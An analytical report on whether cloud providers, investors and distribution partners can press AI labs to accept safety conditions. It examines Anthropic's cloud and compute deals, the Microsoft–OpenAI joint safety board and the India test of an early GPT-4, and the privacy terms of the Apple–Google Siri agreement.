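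The end customers place these orders, and the cloud company is a channel between them and Anthropic. Because Anthropic sets the price and delivers the service, it counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI has told its investors and staff that this method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Subtracting the cloud companies' share would have lowered Anthropic's 2025 revenue by about 8%.

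Whether a cloud company is a channel or a buyer affects how much Anthropic would lose in a dispute with it. Suppose a cloud company handles $1 billion of Claude sales a year, of which Anthropic keeps $840 million after the fee, and then stops offering the model. If customers who account for 70% of those sales start buying directly from Anthropic, it keeps $700 million, only $140 million less than before. If customers who account for 84% do so, Anthropic loses nothing except the cost of selling to them itself.

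If a cloud company stopped selling Claude, some of its customers would not move to another supplier to keep using it. A hospital that has approved AWS for patient records, for example, might choose another model on Bedrock rather than approve a new supplier. If most customers did the same, the cloud company would have nearly as much power over Anthropic as a single buyer accounting for the same sales. Nobody outside these companies knows how many customers would switch models, because no large cloud company has stopped selling Claude.

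Amazon and Google have other kinds of influence as distributors. At the end of 2025, they were collecting 60% of the $909 million that Anthropic's customers owed it, up from 42% a year earlier. A dispute with them could delay about $545 million in payments, even though Anthropic has its own contracts with the customers. Amazon and Google can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Long Yue reports a warning in the prospectus that this could influence how much computing they give Anthropic and how hard they promote Claude.

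### Investment without votes

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, $8 billion of it in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and $10 billion in non-voting preferred stock. EconoTimes reports that Amazon could invest another $15 billion under an existing agreement, and that Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of non-voting shares at the public offering price.

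These investments give Amazon and Google little formal control. Anthropic created a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by its business partners, and neither Amazon nor Google can use theirs to elect directors who favour stricter testing. Amazon's agreement also caps its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

An investor has more leverage with money it has promised but not yet paid. If the agreement allowed it, the investor could withhold the next instalment unless Anthropic accepted a safety condition. But Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could manage without Amazon's $15 billion for a while.

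The known conditions on Amazon's and Google's funding are commercial. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and that Amazon's funding is linked to computing capacity. Anthropic redacted the targets in the public versions of the agreements.

A revenue target could discourage safety testing. Suppose Anthropic must reach a certain level of sales by December, and a two-month outside evaluation would delay its next model from November to January. The evaluation would then put investment money at risk as well as two months of sales.

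Amazon also has a large financial interest in Anthropic's success. Fortune put Amazon's holding at about $74 billion on paper, based on a valuation that later investors more than doubled. A 1% fall in the value of that holding would cost Amazon $740 million, about twice what it and Google together earned in distribution fees in 2025. This interest makes it less credible that Amazon would seriously harm Anthropic in a dispute. It also gives Amazon a reason to want Anthropic to avoid a disaster, although much of the harm from one might fall on people who own no shares in either company.

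### Computing that Anthropic must pay for

The cloud companies' greatest power over Anthropic comes from supplying its computing. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion in hosting and computing commitments that it could not cancel. Rijo reports that by 2 November 2026, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. That total includes some contracts that Anthropic can partly cancel.

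Its minimum commitments to the three largest cloud companies changed even while it was preparing to sell shares:

| Filing | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential draft, which Reuters described on 29 September 2026 | $111.1bn | $110bn | $31.4bn |
| 26 October 2026 | $114.5bn | $110bn | about $44.5bn |
| 2 November 2026 | $121.3bn | $110.0bn | $44.9bn |

The September figures come from *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), and the November figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The October figure for Microsoft is the three companies' $269 billion total minus the other two companies' figures.

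Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the computers. The Amazon commitment runs from May 2026 to April 2036 and averages $11 billion a year. Anthropic's own customers can mostly reduce their spending at short notice, so Anthropic would bear the loss if demand fell. Kahn says this mismatch could squeeze the company badly.

In 2026, however, Anthropic had too little computing capacity. Demand for its coding and office products was higher than it expected, and it scrambled for capacity from Google, SpaceX and others, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. In the third quarter, it rented $5.0 billion of short-term capacity and had an operating loss of $567 million. If that capacity had been 12% cheaper, Anthropic would have made a small operating profit.

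### Why the supplier matters more than most customers

A lab that is short of computing capacity can lose far more when a supplier refuses to sell to it than when a customer of the same size leaves. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers in the first half of 2026 and earned $16.3 billion from them, or about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar of computing.

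When other customers are waiting for capacity, Anthropic loses very little if a customer paying $100 million a year leaves. But if a cloud company refuses to supply computing that costs $100 million a year, Anthropic might have to turn away $680 million in sales.

The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Anthropic could look for the capacity elsewhere. Paying double for it would cost an extra $100 million a year. Anthropic could also take computers away from research, where it spent $9.7 billion in the same half-year, but this would slow work on its next models.

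The cloud company, by contrast, might lose almost nothing when computing is scarce. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), quotes an internal document in which one cloud company noted that if its partner lab couldn't pay, it could resell or use the infrastructure it had built for the lab.

A large cloud company is better placed than any single customer to make Anthropic accept a costly safety condition. It could offer new capacity only if an outside body tests Anthropic's next model before release. Anthropic would have a strong reason to agree, and the cloud company could easily sell the capacity to someone else if Anthropic refused.

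This leverage applies mainly to capacity that Anthropic has not yet contracted for. Anthropic can end its deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it, according to terms Anthropic disclosed on 10 November and reported in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). If Amazon withheld promised servers to force a safety condition on Anthropic, it might free Anthropic from a $110 billion commitment. But Anthropic often buys more capacity, and each new purchase gives the supplier a chance to ask for concessions. Its minimum commitment to Google grew by about $10 billion in the five weeks before 2 November.

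Anthropic can limit any one supplier's power by using several. It has agreements with xAI for up to $84.5 billion of capacity through 2029 and about $161.2 billion in equipment leases tied to the chip company Broadcom. Dina describes the xAI agreements as easier to leave than the big cloud deals. These alternatives are only partly independent, because xAI makes the rival Grok models.

Moving work between suppliers is also slow. Amazon and Google design AI chips that labs can use only through those two companies' clouds, and software written for Amazon's chips doesn't run on other companies' chips. A lab that moves away from Amazon may therefore have to change its chips and software as well as its cloud. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and FTC staff found signs in its public code that the move was still under way 17 months later.

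### Rights that cloud companies negotiate

FTC staff used the agency's power to demand internal documents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies supplied information up to September 2024. The published report usually doesn't name the companies when it describes a private contract term, so a given term may come from Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI rather than from Anthropic's partnership with Amazon or Google.

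At least one partnership lets the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gives the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Such rights can give the cloud company a chance to raise a safety concern before a release, but they don't oblige the lab to act on it. The staff found that companies varied in how much they used these rights.

Several contracts restrict how far a lab can share the benefits of a partnership with other cloud companies. Other contracts require parity, meaning the cloud's customers must get as good a deal as the lab's direct customers or those of another cloud. One cloud company said it had sought parity in the timing of models and updates, features, prices, marketing and pay for salespeople. It called simultaneous release its core request.

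In at least one partnership, the lab effectively could not release a new model on its own service before its partner's cloud had it. This seemingly commercial term could help or harm safety. A cloud company that insisted on testing a model before hosting it could delay the release everywhere. But the contract might also prevent a lab from starting cautiously by offering a risky new model to a few closely monitored customers on its own service.

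Some cloud companies also gained access to their partners' training methods, revenue and customer numbers, and details of unreleased or advanced models. At least one partnership placed employees of one company inside the other. Such access would help a cloud company check whether a lab was keeping a promise about how it trained or tested its models, which ordinary customers can rarely do.

The cloud company can use the same knowledge to compete with the lab. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and another described its partnership as a bridge until its own model caught up. A lab might reasonably resist giving a cloud company more access for safety checks if it expected the information to reach a rival team.

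### Whether either company has asked for safety

The FTC report describes no safety condition that Amazon or Google placed on Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that they never asked for one, because FTC staff were studying competition, the documents are more than two years old, and the published version leaves out many details. A condition could also be in the blacked-out parts of Anthropic's financing agreements or in contracts Anthropic did not publish.

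Bedrock's ban on training on customers' data protects privacy but doesn't limit which models Anthropic releases. Amazon could also require Anthropic to give an outside evaluator two months with each new model before Bedrock offers it.

Amazon and Google could also put such a requirement in the rules of their marketplaces, so that it covered every lab that wanted to sell there. They could easily enforce it by refusing to list any model that lacked the evaluation. Applying the rule to small models would be expensive, however, because there are so many of them. Microsoft alone offered nearly 1,700 models on its cloud in May 2024. A marketplace could limit the requirement to the most capable models.

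### Why a cloud company might not ask

Cloud companies earn more when customers use more AI, so they usually lose money when a rule delays models or makes them refuse more requests. One cloud company's internal list of reasons for partnering with an AI lab began with the lab's large spending commitment. But the effect on revenue differs across parts of the business. If a safety condition reduced Claude sales on a marketplace by $100 million, the cloud company would lose about $16 million in fees but still collect the minimum that Anthropic owes for computing.

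Competition between marketplaces could add to the loss. If Amazon kept a new Claude model off Bedrock for two months to wait for an evaluation and Google did not wait, some of Amazon's customers would probably use the model on Google's cloud. Amazon would lose the fees and perhaps some of those customers' other cloud business without delaying the model's use. The two companies could avoid this by adopting the same rule, but an agreement between competitors to keep products off the market could break competition law. It would be safer for each to adopt an independent body's standard without consulting the other.

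Google might instead profit from the delay if a condition applied only to Claude. Suppose $100 million of spending moved from Claude on Google's cloud to Google's own model, Gemini. Google would lose $16 million in fees and gain $100 million in sales, before the cost of running Gemini. Anthropic would have good reason to suspect that the condition was meant to help Gemini. Amazon, which sells its own Nova models on Bedrock, would face the same suspicion.

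Google could answer this by putting Gemini through the same evaluation and letting an outside body decide whether each model passed. That would make the condition fairer, but it would delay Google's releases. A company that thought the evaluation was worth the delay could start with its own model, without needing leverage over Anthropic.

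## Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety review

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to check powerful new models before release. In 2022, however, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public before the board had reviewed it. The board is the closest known example of a large commercial partner helping to decide whether a lab's model was ready. Neither Amazon nor Google is known to share a safety review with Anthropic.

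### How the review worked

In *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, written for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described the safety review process it set up with OpenAI in 2021. The two companies together chose capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that would trigger a review. The review was supposed to happen before a model's first release or its use in a product.

Staff prepared documents for the board that set out each model's risks, how they had measured them and what they had done to reduce them. The evidence could include adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and outside evaluations. The review also covered the model's capabilities. GPT-4 and several other frontier models went through this process.

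After the joint review of the model, Microsoft alone reviewed the product that used it. A search engine and a coding assistant can use the same model but need different filters, so a model that passed the joint review could still be unsafe in a particular product.

Formally, the joint review was a development condition because it applied before a model's first release to anyone, while Microsoft's second review was only a deployment condition. Microsoft did not say that it had demanded the joint board or that OpenAI had resisted it. Both companies may have wanted the board, in which case it is not evidence of Microsoft's leverage.

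Microsoft also did not say who sat on the board or whether it could block a release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article about a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, recounts that in winter 2022 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The board could therefore withhold approval from part of a release, at least for a while, but it is less clear whether OpenAI could have gone ahead without that approval.

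In May 2026, a court heard a deposition from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Techyes (2026), Murati testified that Altman had falsely said OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. If so, the review was at least formal enough that people thought they needed a legal reason to skip it. Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related". Musk lost the lawsuit because he had filed it too late, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reports. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman misled her.

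Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, told Roose (2024) of the New York Times that the company's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. None of these accounts describes the board stopping a release, though it may still have had influence, since a review can improve a model without delaying it.

### The test in India

In November 2022, Microsoft publicly tested a chatbot codenamed "Sidney" in India, and some users complained about its behaviour, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Semafor reported that Microsoft did not at first disclose the test.

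Kokotajlo said that some OpenAI employees believed the test used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, initially denied this. He said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had approved it. After the New York Times published its article, Microsoft reversed its denial. Shaw said Bing had run a small trial, or "flight", that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later.

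Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft has confirmed its most important part. Shaw's reference to a predecessor is harder to explain, because Microsoft had dated the joint process to 2021. The companies may have changed the board's name or form after it reviewed GPT-4.

A New Yorker investigation, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, describes an employee asking Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning the test. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

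TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment in India among the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023. The firing penalised OpenAI's head for a test that Microsoft had run, and Microsoft kept its access to GPT-4.

OpenAI also warned Microsoft against putting the early model into Bing because it gave "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023 anyway, about five weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4, as GeekWire noted. The chatbot told one journalist that it wanted to be human, and it behaved more strangely in long conversations. In response, Microsoft limited them to five turns.

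Microsoft said that its experts and OpenAI's had tested the model extensively before the launch and that it had released the product gradually. This could well be true, because even extensive testing can miss or underestimate a problem. But the complaints from India were about three months old by then, and reviewers could have used them to look for the problem.

In this dispute, OpenAI wanted more caution than Microsoft, its largest partner. Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to hurry, because Bing could offer a new kind of search before its competitors. A safety review that depends on a partner's caution is weakest when that partner is about to launch its own product, because the partner then has the most reason to hurry.

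### How the agreements changed

OpenAI began the partnership in the weaker position. In 2019 it needed money and computing power, and it agreed to move its work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

Microsoft's bargaining power already affected safety when it negotiated its deal with OpenAI. According to the New Yorker, Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the deal. The first was to keep OpenAI's "merge-and-assist" promise, under which it might one day stop competing with other developers of advanced AI and work with them. Altman agreed, but Amodei found that someone had added a provision that let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. When Altman denied that the provision existed, Amodei read it aloud and eventually made a colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman has since said he doesn't remember this.

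Investors commonly use a veto on mergers to protect their money. Microsoft's veto also let it stop OpenAI from keeping a safety promise, even if Microsoft had no objection to the promise itself.

The companies have since rewritten their agreement at least twice. Microsoft announced new versions in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
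|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | 32.5%, before dilution by recent funding rounds | About 27%, worth about $135bn | 27% |
| Access to OpenAI's technology | Rights to OpenAI's models, products and research | Models and products until 2032; research methods until 2030 or AGI, whichever comes first | Models and products until 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Exclusive rights to the technology; first refusal on OpenAI's computing | Exclusive rights until AGI; no first refusal on computing | None, but products ship first on Azure |
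| OpenAI's spending commitment | Agreed to use Azure | Another $250bn of Azure services | No new commitment announced |
| Safety provision | Joint review from 2021 | "Appropriate safety guardrails" on models after AGI | None announced |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for a program that can do anything a human can. Under the October agreement, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The panel would decide whether a system counted as AGI, not whether it was safe, so it did not replace the safety board. OpenAI's claim would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, so Microsoft had a large financial interest in having someone else check it.

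The guardrails are closer to a safety condition. They apply to Microsoft's rights to use models that OpenAI builds after AGI, which suggests that they restrict Microsoft more than OpenAI. Microsoft did not say who would choose the guardrails or what would happen if it ignored them.

The October agreement included two other technical limits. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI declared it, the models would be subject to a computing cap set far above what developers used for the leading models of the time. OpenAI could release open-weight models only if they met certain capability criteria. Both limits might reduce risk, but they also have obvious commercial uses. The first could stop Microsoft from overtaking OpenAI with OpenAI's own methods, and the second could stop OpenAI from giving away models that Microsoft had paid to sell exclusively.

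The April agreement removed much of the reason for arguing about AGI. OpenAI will still pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, but the total is capped and the payments no longer depend on technical progress. Microsoft's announcement of the new terms doesn't mention safety, the expert panel or the joint board. Such summaries leave out most of a contract, so some safety terms may remain in force.

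### How each company found alternatives

OpenAI began to diversify its cloud providers before Microsoft gave it full permission. The October agreement let it sell its consumer products through any cloud and serve US national security customers wherever they kept their data. For most customers, it still had to keep its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, on Azure. By the following April, OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

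Quartz (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Microsoft considered suing Amazon and OpenAI over the $50 billion Amazon deal, apparently to protect its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. The April agreement resolved the dispute by letting OpenAI sell everything on any cloud. By contrast, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI is known to have threatened the other over the test in India.

Microsoft has also found other suppliers. It now sells Claude on its cloud, where Anthropic is also a large customer, and GitHub Copilot offers models from several labs. Microsoft could not pursue AGI independently until the October agreement allowed it to. Wheatley described Microsoft replacing other labs' models with its own to save money.

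The two companies still do a lot of business together. Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In the next quarter it received $10 billion, about two-thirds more than the previous year's quarterly average. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, puts that $10 billion at about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, more than the company earned from Xbox or from search and advertising.

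OpenAI is therefore about as important to Microsoft's revenue as each of Anthropic's two largest customers was to Anthropic's in 2025. If Microsoft insisted on a safety review that OpenAI disliked, it would risk annoying one of its biggest customers. The $250 billion commitment gives Microsoft some protection, because OpenAI would need more than six years to spend it at the latest quarter's rate, even if all of that quarter's $10 billion had been for Azure.

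### What Microsoft could threaten now

Suppose Microsoft asked OpenAI to hold every new model until the joint board approved it, and OpenAI refused.

Microsoft could keep the model off Azure. Before April 2026, this could have closed off OpenAI's main route to cloud customers, but those customers can now buy the same model from another cloud. Microsoft has also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, so OpenAI should lose less income when Microsoft sells fewer OpenAI models. OpenAI might gain income if the customers moved to a cloud that does pay it a share.

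OpenAI's promise to ship products first on Azure gives Microsoft little power to stop a release it considers unsafe. The promise has an exception for cases where Microsoft cannot support the necessary capabilities and chooses not to. If that exception covers a model that Microsoft declines to host on safety grounds, OpenAI could launch it elsewhere. If it doesn't, Microsoft could use the promise to delay the release, but OpenAI would have good reason to challenge a delay that lasted months.

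Withholding computing capacity would hurt OpenAI more. But Microsoft, like Anthropic's suppliers, has leverage mainly over capacity it has not yet agreed to provide, and OpenAI could also seek that capacity from Amazon, Google or others.

The cap on revenue-share payments makes a delay somewhat cheaper for Microsoft. If OpenAI would otherwise reach the cap in 2029, Microsoft would receive the same total slightly later after a two-month delay to one model. It would permanently lose some of the money only if OpenAI was never going to reach the cap. In either case, Microsoft's 27% stake gives it a much larger interest in OpenAI's growth than the payments do. At the October 2025 valuation, a 1% fall in the value of that stake would cost Microsoft $1.35 billion.

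### Whether a joint review could survive

It is unclear whether the joint board still meets. OpenAI has built up its own release oversight since the test in India. It formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and that September it removed Altman from the committee and gave the committee authority to delay launches until its safety concerns were resolved (Fortune, 2024). In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described this committee and an internal Safety Advisory Group as the bodies that oversee its releases.

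The committee has an advantage over the joint board because its decisions can cover a model on every cloud. But the committee is part of OpenAI, so it cannot replace a check by a partner with different interests.

Microsoft and OpenAI probably set up the joint review partly because they depended on each other. Microsoft was building products on a model it had not trained, so it needed OpenAI's evidence about the risks. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing and sales, so it had a reason to provide that evidence. A shared review also saved work because both companies were releasing the same model.

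The companies' dependence on each other made the review difficult to enforce. OpenAI could have responded to the India test by withholding later versions of GPT-4, but that would have risked a serious dispute with Microsoft, its main supplier and investor. Microsoft would have faced a similar problem if OpenAI had skipped a review, because it had no comparable lab to turn to. Neither company had much reason to fear a penalty, since the only one available would have badly damaged both.

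A smaller penalty might have worked better. The companies could have agreed that anyone who released a model without approval had to withdraw it for a month, or pay a fixed sum to fund outside testing. OpenAI could then have punished Microsoft for the India test without ending the partnership.

Having alternatives could make a joint review easier to enforce. In 2022, Microsoft had no good substitute for GPT-4. Today it could use Claude or one of its own models in a product until OpenAI's model passed, so its threat to wait would be more credible. OpenAI could refuse to give Microsoft early versions of its models, if the licence allowed this, without losing access to every large cloud. But neither company could control what the other did with third parties. Even if Microsoft kept an unreviewed model out of its own products, OpenAI could sell it through Amazon.

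A joint board with each cloud provider might not solve this. Suppose OpenAI had separate boards with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and each board independently objected to one model in ten.

| Rule for releasing a model | Share of models blocked |
|---|---|
| A single joint board must approve | 10% |
| Any one of three boards may approve | 0.1% |
| All three boards must approve | 27.1% |

If each cloud could release whatever its own board approved, OpenAI would almost always find somewhere to launch. If all three boards had to agree, it would face nearly three times as many objections as with one board, and some might come from clouds that wanted to protect their own models. The boards would see the same evidence and often object to the same models, so these differences would be smaller. OpenAI would still have good reason to prefer one reviewer that every cloud accepted.

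Microsoft's separate product review is more likely to survive. Microsoft can apply it to GPT, Claude or its own models without any lab's agreement, and can decline to use a model that fails. But the review would cover only Microsoft's products, and Microsoft, which went ahead in India without waiting for the board, would be judging its own launches.

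## Apple's choice of a model for Siri

Apple, like Microsoft, wanted to build its products on another company's model, but it compared several labs before choosing Google in January 2026. Apple obtained strict terms on its users' data, even though the fee it reportedly pays is small by Google's standards.

### How Apple settled on Google

Apple badly needed a better model by then. It had repeatedly postponed a new version of Siri, its voice assistant, and some customers had sued because the iPhone 16 went on sale without AI features Apple had advertised. Many people expected the version promised for 2026 to use Apple's own models, but Fortune (2026) reported that those models were apparently not ready.

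On 12 January, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). They said in a joint statement that Apple had decided "after careful evaluation" that Google's technology was the most capable foundation. They did not give a price or name the other candidates.

Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) repeated the news agency's earlier report that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year. According to other press reports, Anthropic wanted a higher price and OpenAI declined to become the main supplier. If those reports are correct, Apple had fewer good alternatives to Google than its evaluation suggests.

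Apple released the new assistant, Siri AI, with iOS 27 on 14 September, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). Siri AI was first available in English, and Apple added more languages on 26 October.

Siri AI runs on Apple's own models rather than on Gemini itself. Apple built five models with Google's help, and its head of AI, Amar Subramanya, called them "distillation-based", according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026). Apple used Gemini's answers in training, with Google's agreement. In 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, Subramanya says that Apple refined four of the models this way. He describes the fifth and most capable, AFM Cloud Pro, as similar in quality to Google's best Gemini models.

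### What Google stood to lose

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so a fee of $1 billion is about 0.25% of its revenue. Each of Anthropic's two largest customers supplied a share of Anthropic's 2025 revenue nearly 50 times as large.

Suppose Google earns 50 cents of profit on each dollar Apple pays. If Google refused one of Apple's conditions and lost the deal, it would lose $500 million a year in profit. It should therefore be willing to pay for extra security on the servers Apple uses. But a two-month delay to every new Gemini model would also affect Google's search engine, its cloud customers and Android phones, and could easily cost more than $500 million.

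The fee may not be all that Google would lose, because Apple can also offer a lab access to its users.

### Distribution as payment

IBTimes UK's *Apple Taps Google Gemini to Power Siri AI* reports that there are more than 2 billion Apple devices. A lab whose model is available on them can reach people who have never looked for its product.

Access to Apple's users was the main attraction for OpenAI when it agreed in 2024 to let Siri pass difficult questions to ChatGPT. Apple wanted better AI for an ageing assistant, and OpenAI wanted more users, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is preparing to sue Apple over a partnership* reports that OpenAI thought the deal could bring in billions of dollars a year. That was conceivable, because $2 billion a year would take about 8.3 million subscribers at $20 a month, or one for every 240 Apple devices.

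But Apple decided how prominent ChatGPT would be, and The Next Web describes ChatGPT as buried behind extra steps. Most users preferred OpenAI's own app. By May 2026, OpenAI's lawyers were considering sending Apple a formal notice alleging breach of contract (Bloomberg, *Apple-OpenAI Alliance Frays, Setting Up Possible Legal Fight*, 2026). Apple's talks with other labs were apparently not among the complaints, because the partnership was never meant to be exclusive (MacRumors, *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership*, 2026).

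Distribution is unreliable compensation for a lab, because the buyer can decide after signing how much of it to deliver. If a lab accepted a safety condition in return for a place in Siri, Apple could later put the lab's product behind three menus. After OpenAI's experience, other labs have good reason to ask for cash or for a contract that specifies where their product will appear.

Google gets much less visibility from its deal with Apple than OpenAI hoped to get from its own. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said that Siri AI uses neither the Gemini app nor Google's assistant, and that its knowledge isn't based on Google Search. A person who asks Siri a question has no particular reason to subscribe to Gemini, and Google doesn't receive the question as data. Google still benefits from Apple's endorsement and from keeping a rival lab from supplying Siri's model.

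Siri AI also reaches far fewer than 2 billion devices. Apple (2026) said in June that Siri AI would require an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, with similar limits on other products. It would not be available in China, or at first on iPhones and iPads in the European Union.

Apple and Google also have an agreement about search. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, according to court documents from the US government's antitrust case. That is 20 times Apple's reported fee to Google for the Siri deal. The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* describes the Siri deal as building on this relationship.

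Google may have been more accommodating over Siri because it wanted to stay on good terms with Apple. But Apple could not easily threaten to end the search agreement over a term in the Siri contract, because doing so would put about $20 billion of its own income at risk to improve a $1 billion purchase. The joint statement doesn't mention search, so any link between the two agreements is speculation.

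### Where the models run and who sees the data

When someone asks Siri a question, software on the device first checks whether a local model can answer it. If not, the device encrypts the request and sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running models on servers. The server uses the data only to answer that request, and Apple says nobody, including Apple, can read or keep it.

Private Cloud Compute originally ran only in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. AFM Cloud Pro runs there because it handles the most demanding work, such as tasks with many steps. Apple therefore no longer owns all the machines that process its users' requests.

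Apple relied on technical checks instead of owning the hardware. An Apple device sends data only to a server that can prove it is running software Apple has approved. Apple publishes this software so that outside researchers can inspect it, and gives them access to working servers in a research mode. It also keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak users' data, the proof has to rest on security technology from at least two independent suppliers, so compromising one supplier is not enough to fake it. Not all of these protections were ready in June, and Apple planned to phase them in over the summer.

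The 2024 arrangement with OpenAI relied more on promises. OpenAI ran ChatGPT itself, outside Private Cloud Compute. When Apple announced the arrangement, it said that Siri would ask users before sending anything to ChatGPT, that their IP addresses would be hidden, and that OpenAI would not store their requests. If a user connected a ChatGPT account, OpenAI's usual data policies applied instead.

| Subject | Google, 2026 | OpenAI, 2024 | Type of condition |
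|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On Apple's devices and servers, or on Google's servers with software Apple controls | On OpenAI's service | Deployment |
| Storing requests | Nobody keeps them | OpenAI doesn't keep them unless the user connects an account | Deployment |
| Permission | Siri chooses the model automatically | Siri asks the user first | Deployment |
| Checking | Devices check the server, and researchers can inspect the software | Apple announced no similar check | Deployment |
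| The model itself | Custom models for Apple | ChatGPT, which OpenAI also offers to everyone | Deployment |

The custom models serve only Apple's users, and Google can still train and release Gemini for everyone else as it likes. So although Apple and Google had to agree on how to train the custom models, that agreement does not seem to be a development condition.

Apple also promises not to train its models on users' private data or their interactions with Siri. This promise mainly limits Apple itself.

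### What the published terms leave out

In its technical description of the five models, Apple says it checks them itself by having people try to provoke harmful answers in many languages and by using separate guardrail models to help enforce its rules on sensitive content.

Neither that description nor the joint statement requires Google to test Gemini for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. They don't require an outside evaluation or give Apple any say over when Google releases a model. The only public terms concern privacy, but the full contract is unpublished and could contain others.

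Apple would need its own safety tests even if Google had tested Gemini thoroughly, because Google's results would not be for the models Apple distills from it. Distillation can pass on a model's abilities without reliably passing on its safeguards. Apple is well placed to run these tests because it controls the finished models and can withhold any that fail.

The privacy terms may also make some misuse harder to detect, because they rule out keeping prompts to check for harmful use. Anthropic keeps prompts for this purpose with Claude Fable 5. A guardrail model could still block an obviously dangerous question when it arrives, but nobody could review a month of requests and notice that 50 harmless-looking questions added up to a plan for an attack. Apple's choice is reasonable for an assistant that mostly finds messages and edits photos, but the risk will grow if Siri becomes able to carry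 out longer and more difficult tasks.

### Why Google accepted the terms

Apple had a strong commercial reason to insist on privacy. It advertises Siri as the most private digital assistant in the world, and a leak of users' messages through Google's servers could hurt iPhone sales. Apple had also shown that it would rather postpone Siri than release a version it considered inadequate. In *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, Welch (2026) reports that Mike Rockwell, who runs Siri's engineering, said earlier attempts had not met the company's standards. The delays gave Apple more reason to want a deal, but also made it more believable that Apple would wait for acceptable terms.

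The terms probably cost Google little compared with the value of the deal. Apple runs four of the five models on its own chips, so Google must provide special servers for only one. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), who work at Google, describe building a platform that meets Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency. Google may be able to reuse some of that work. It announced new confidential computing servers for other customers at the same time (InfoQ, 2026).

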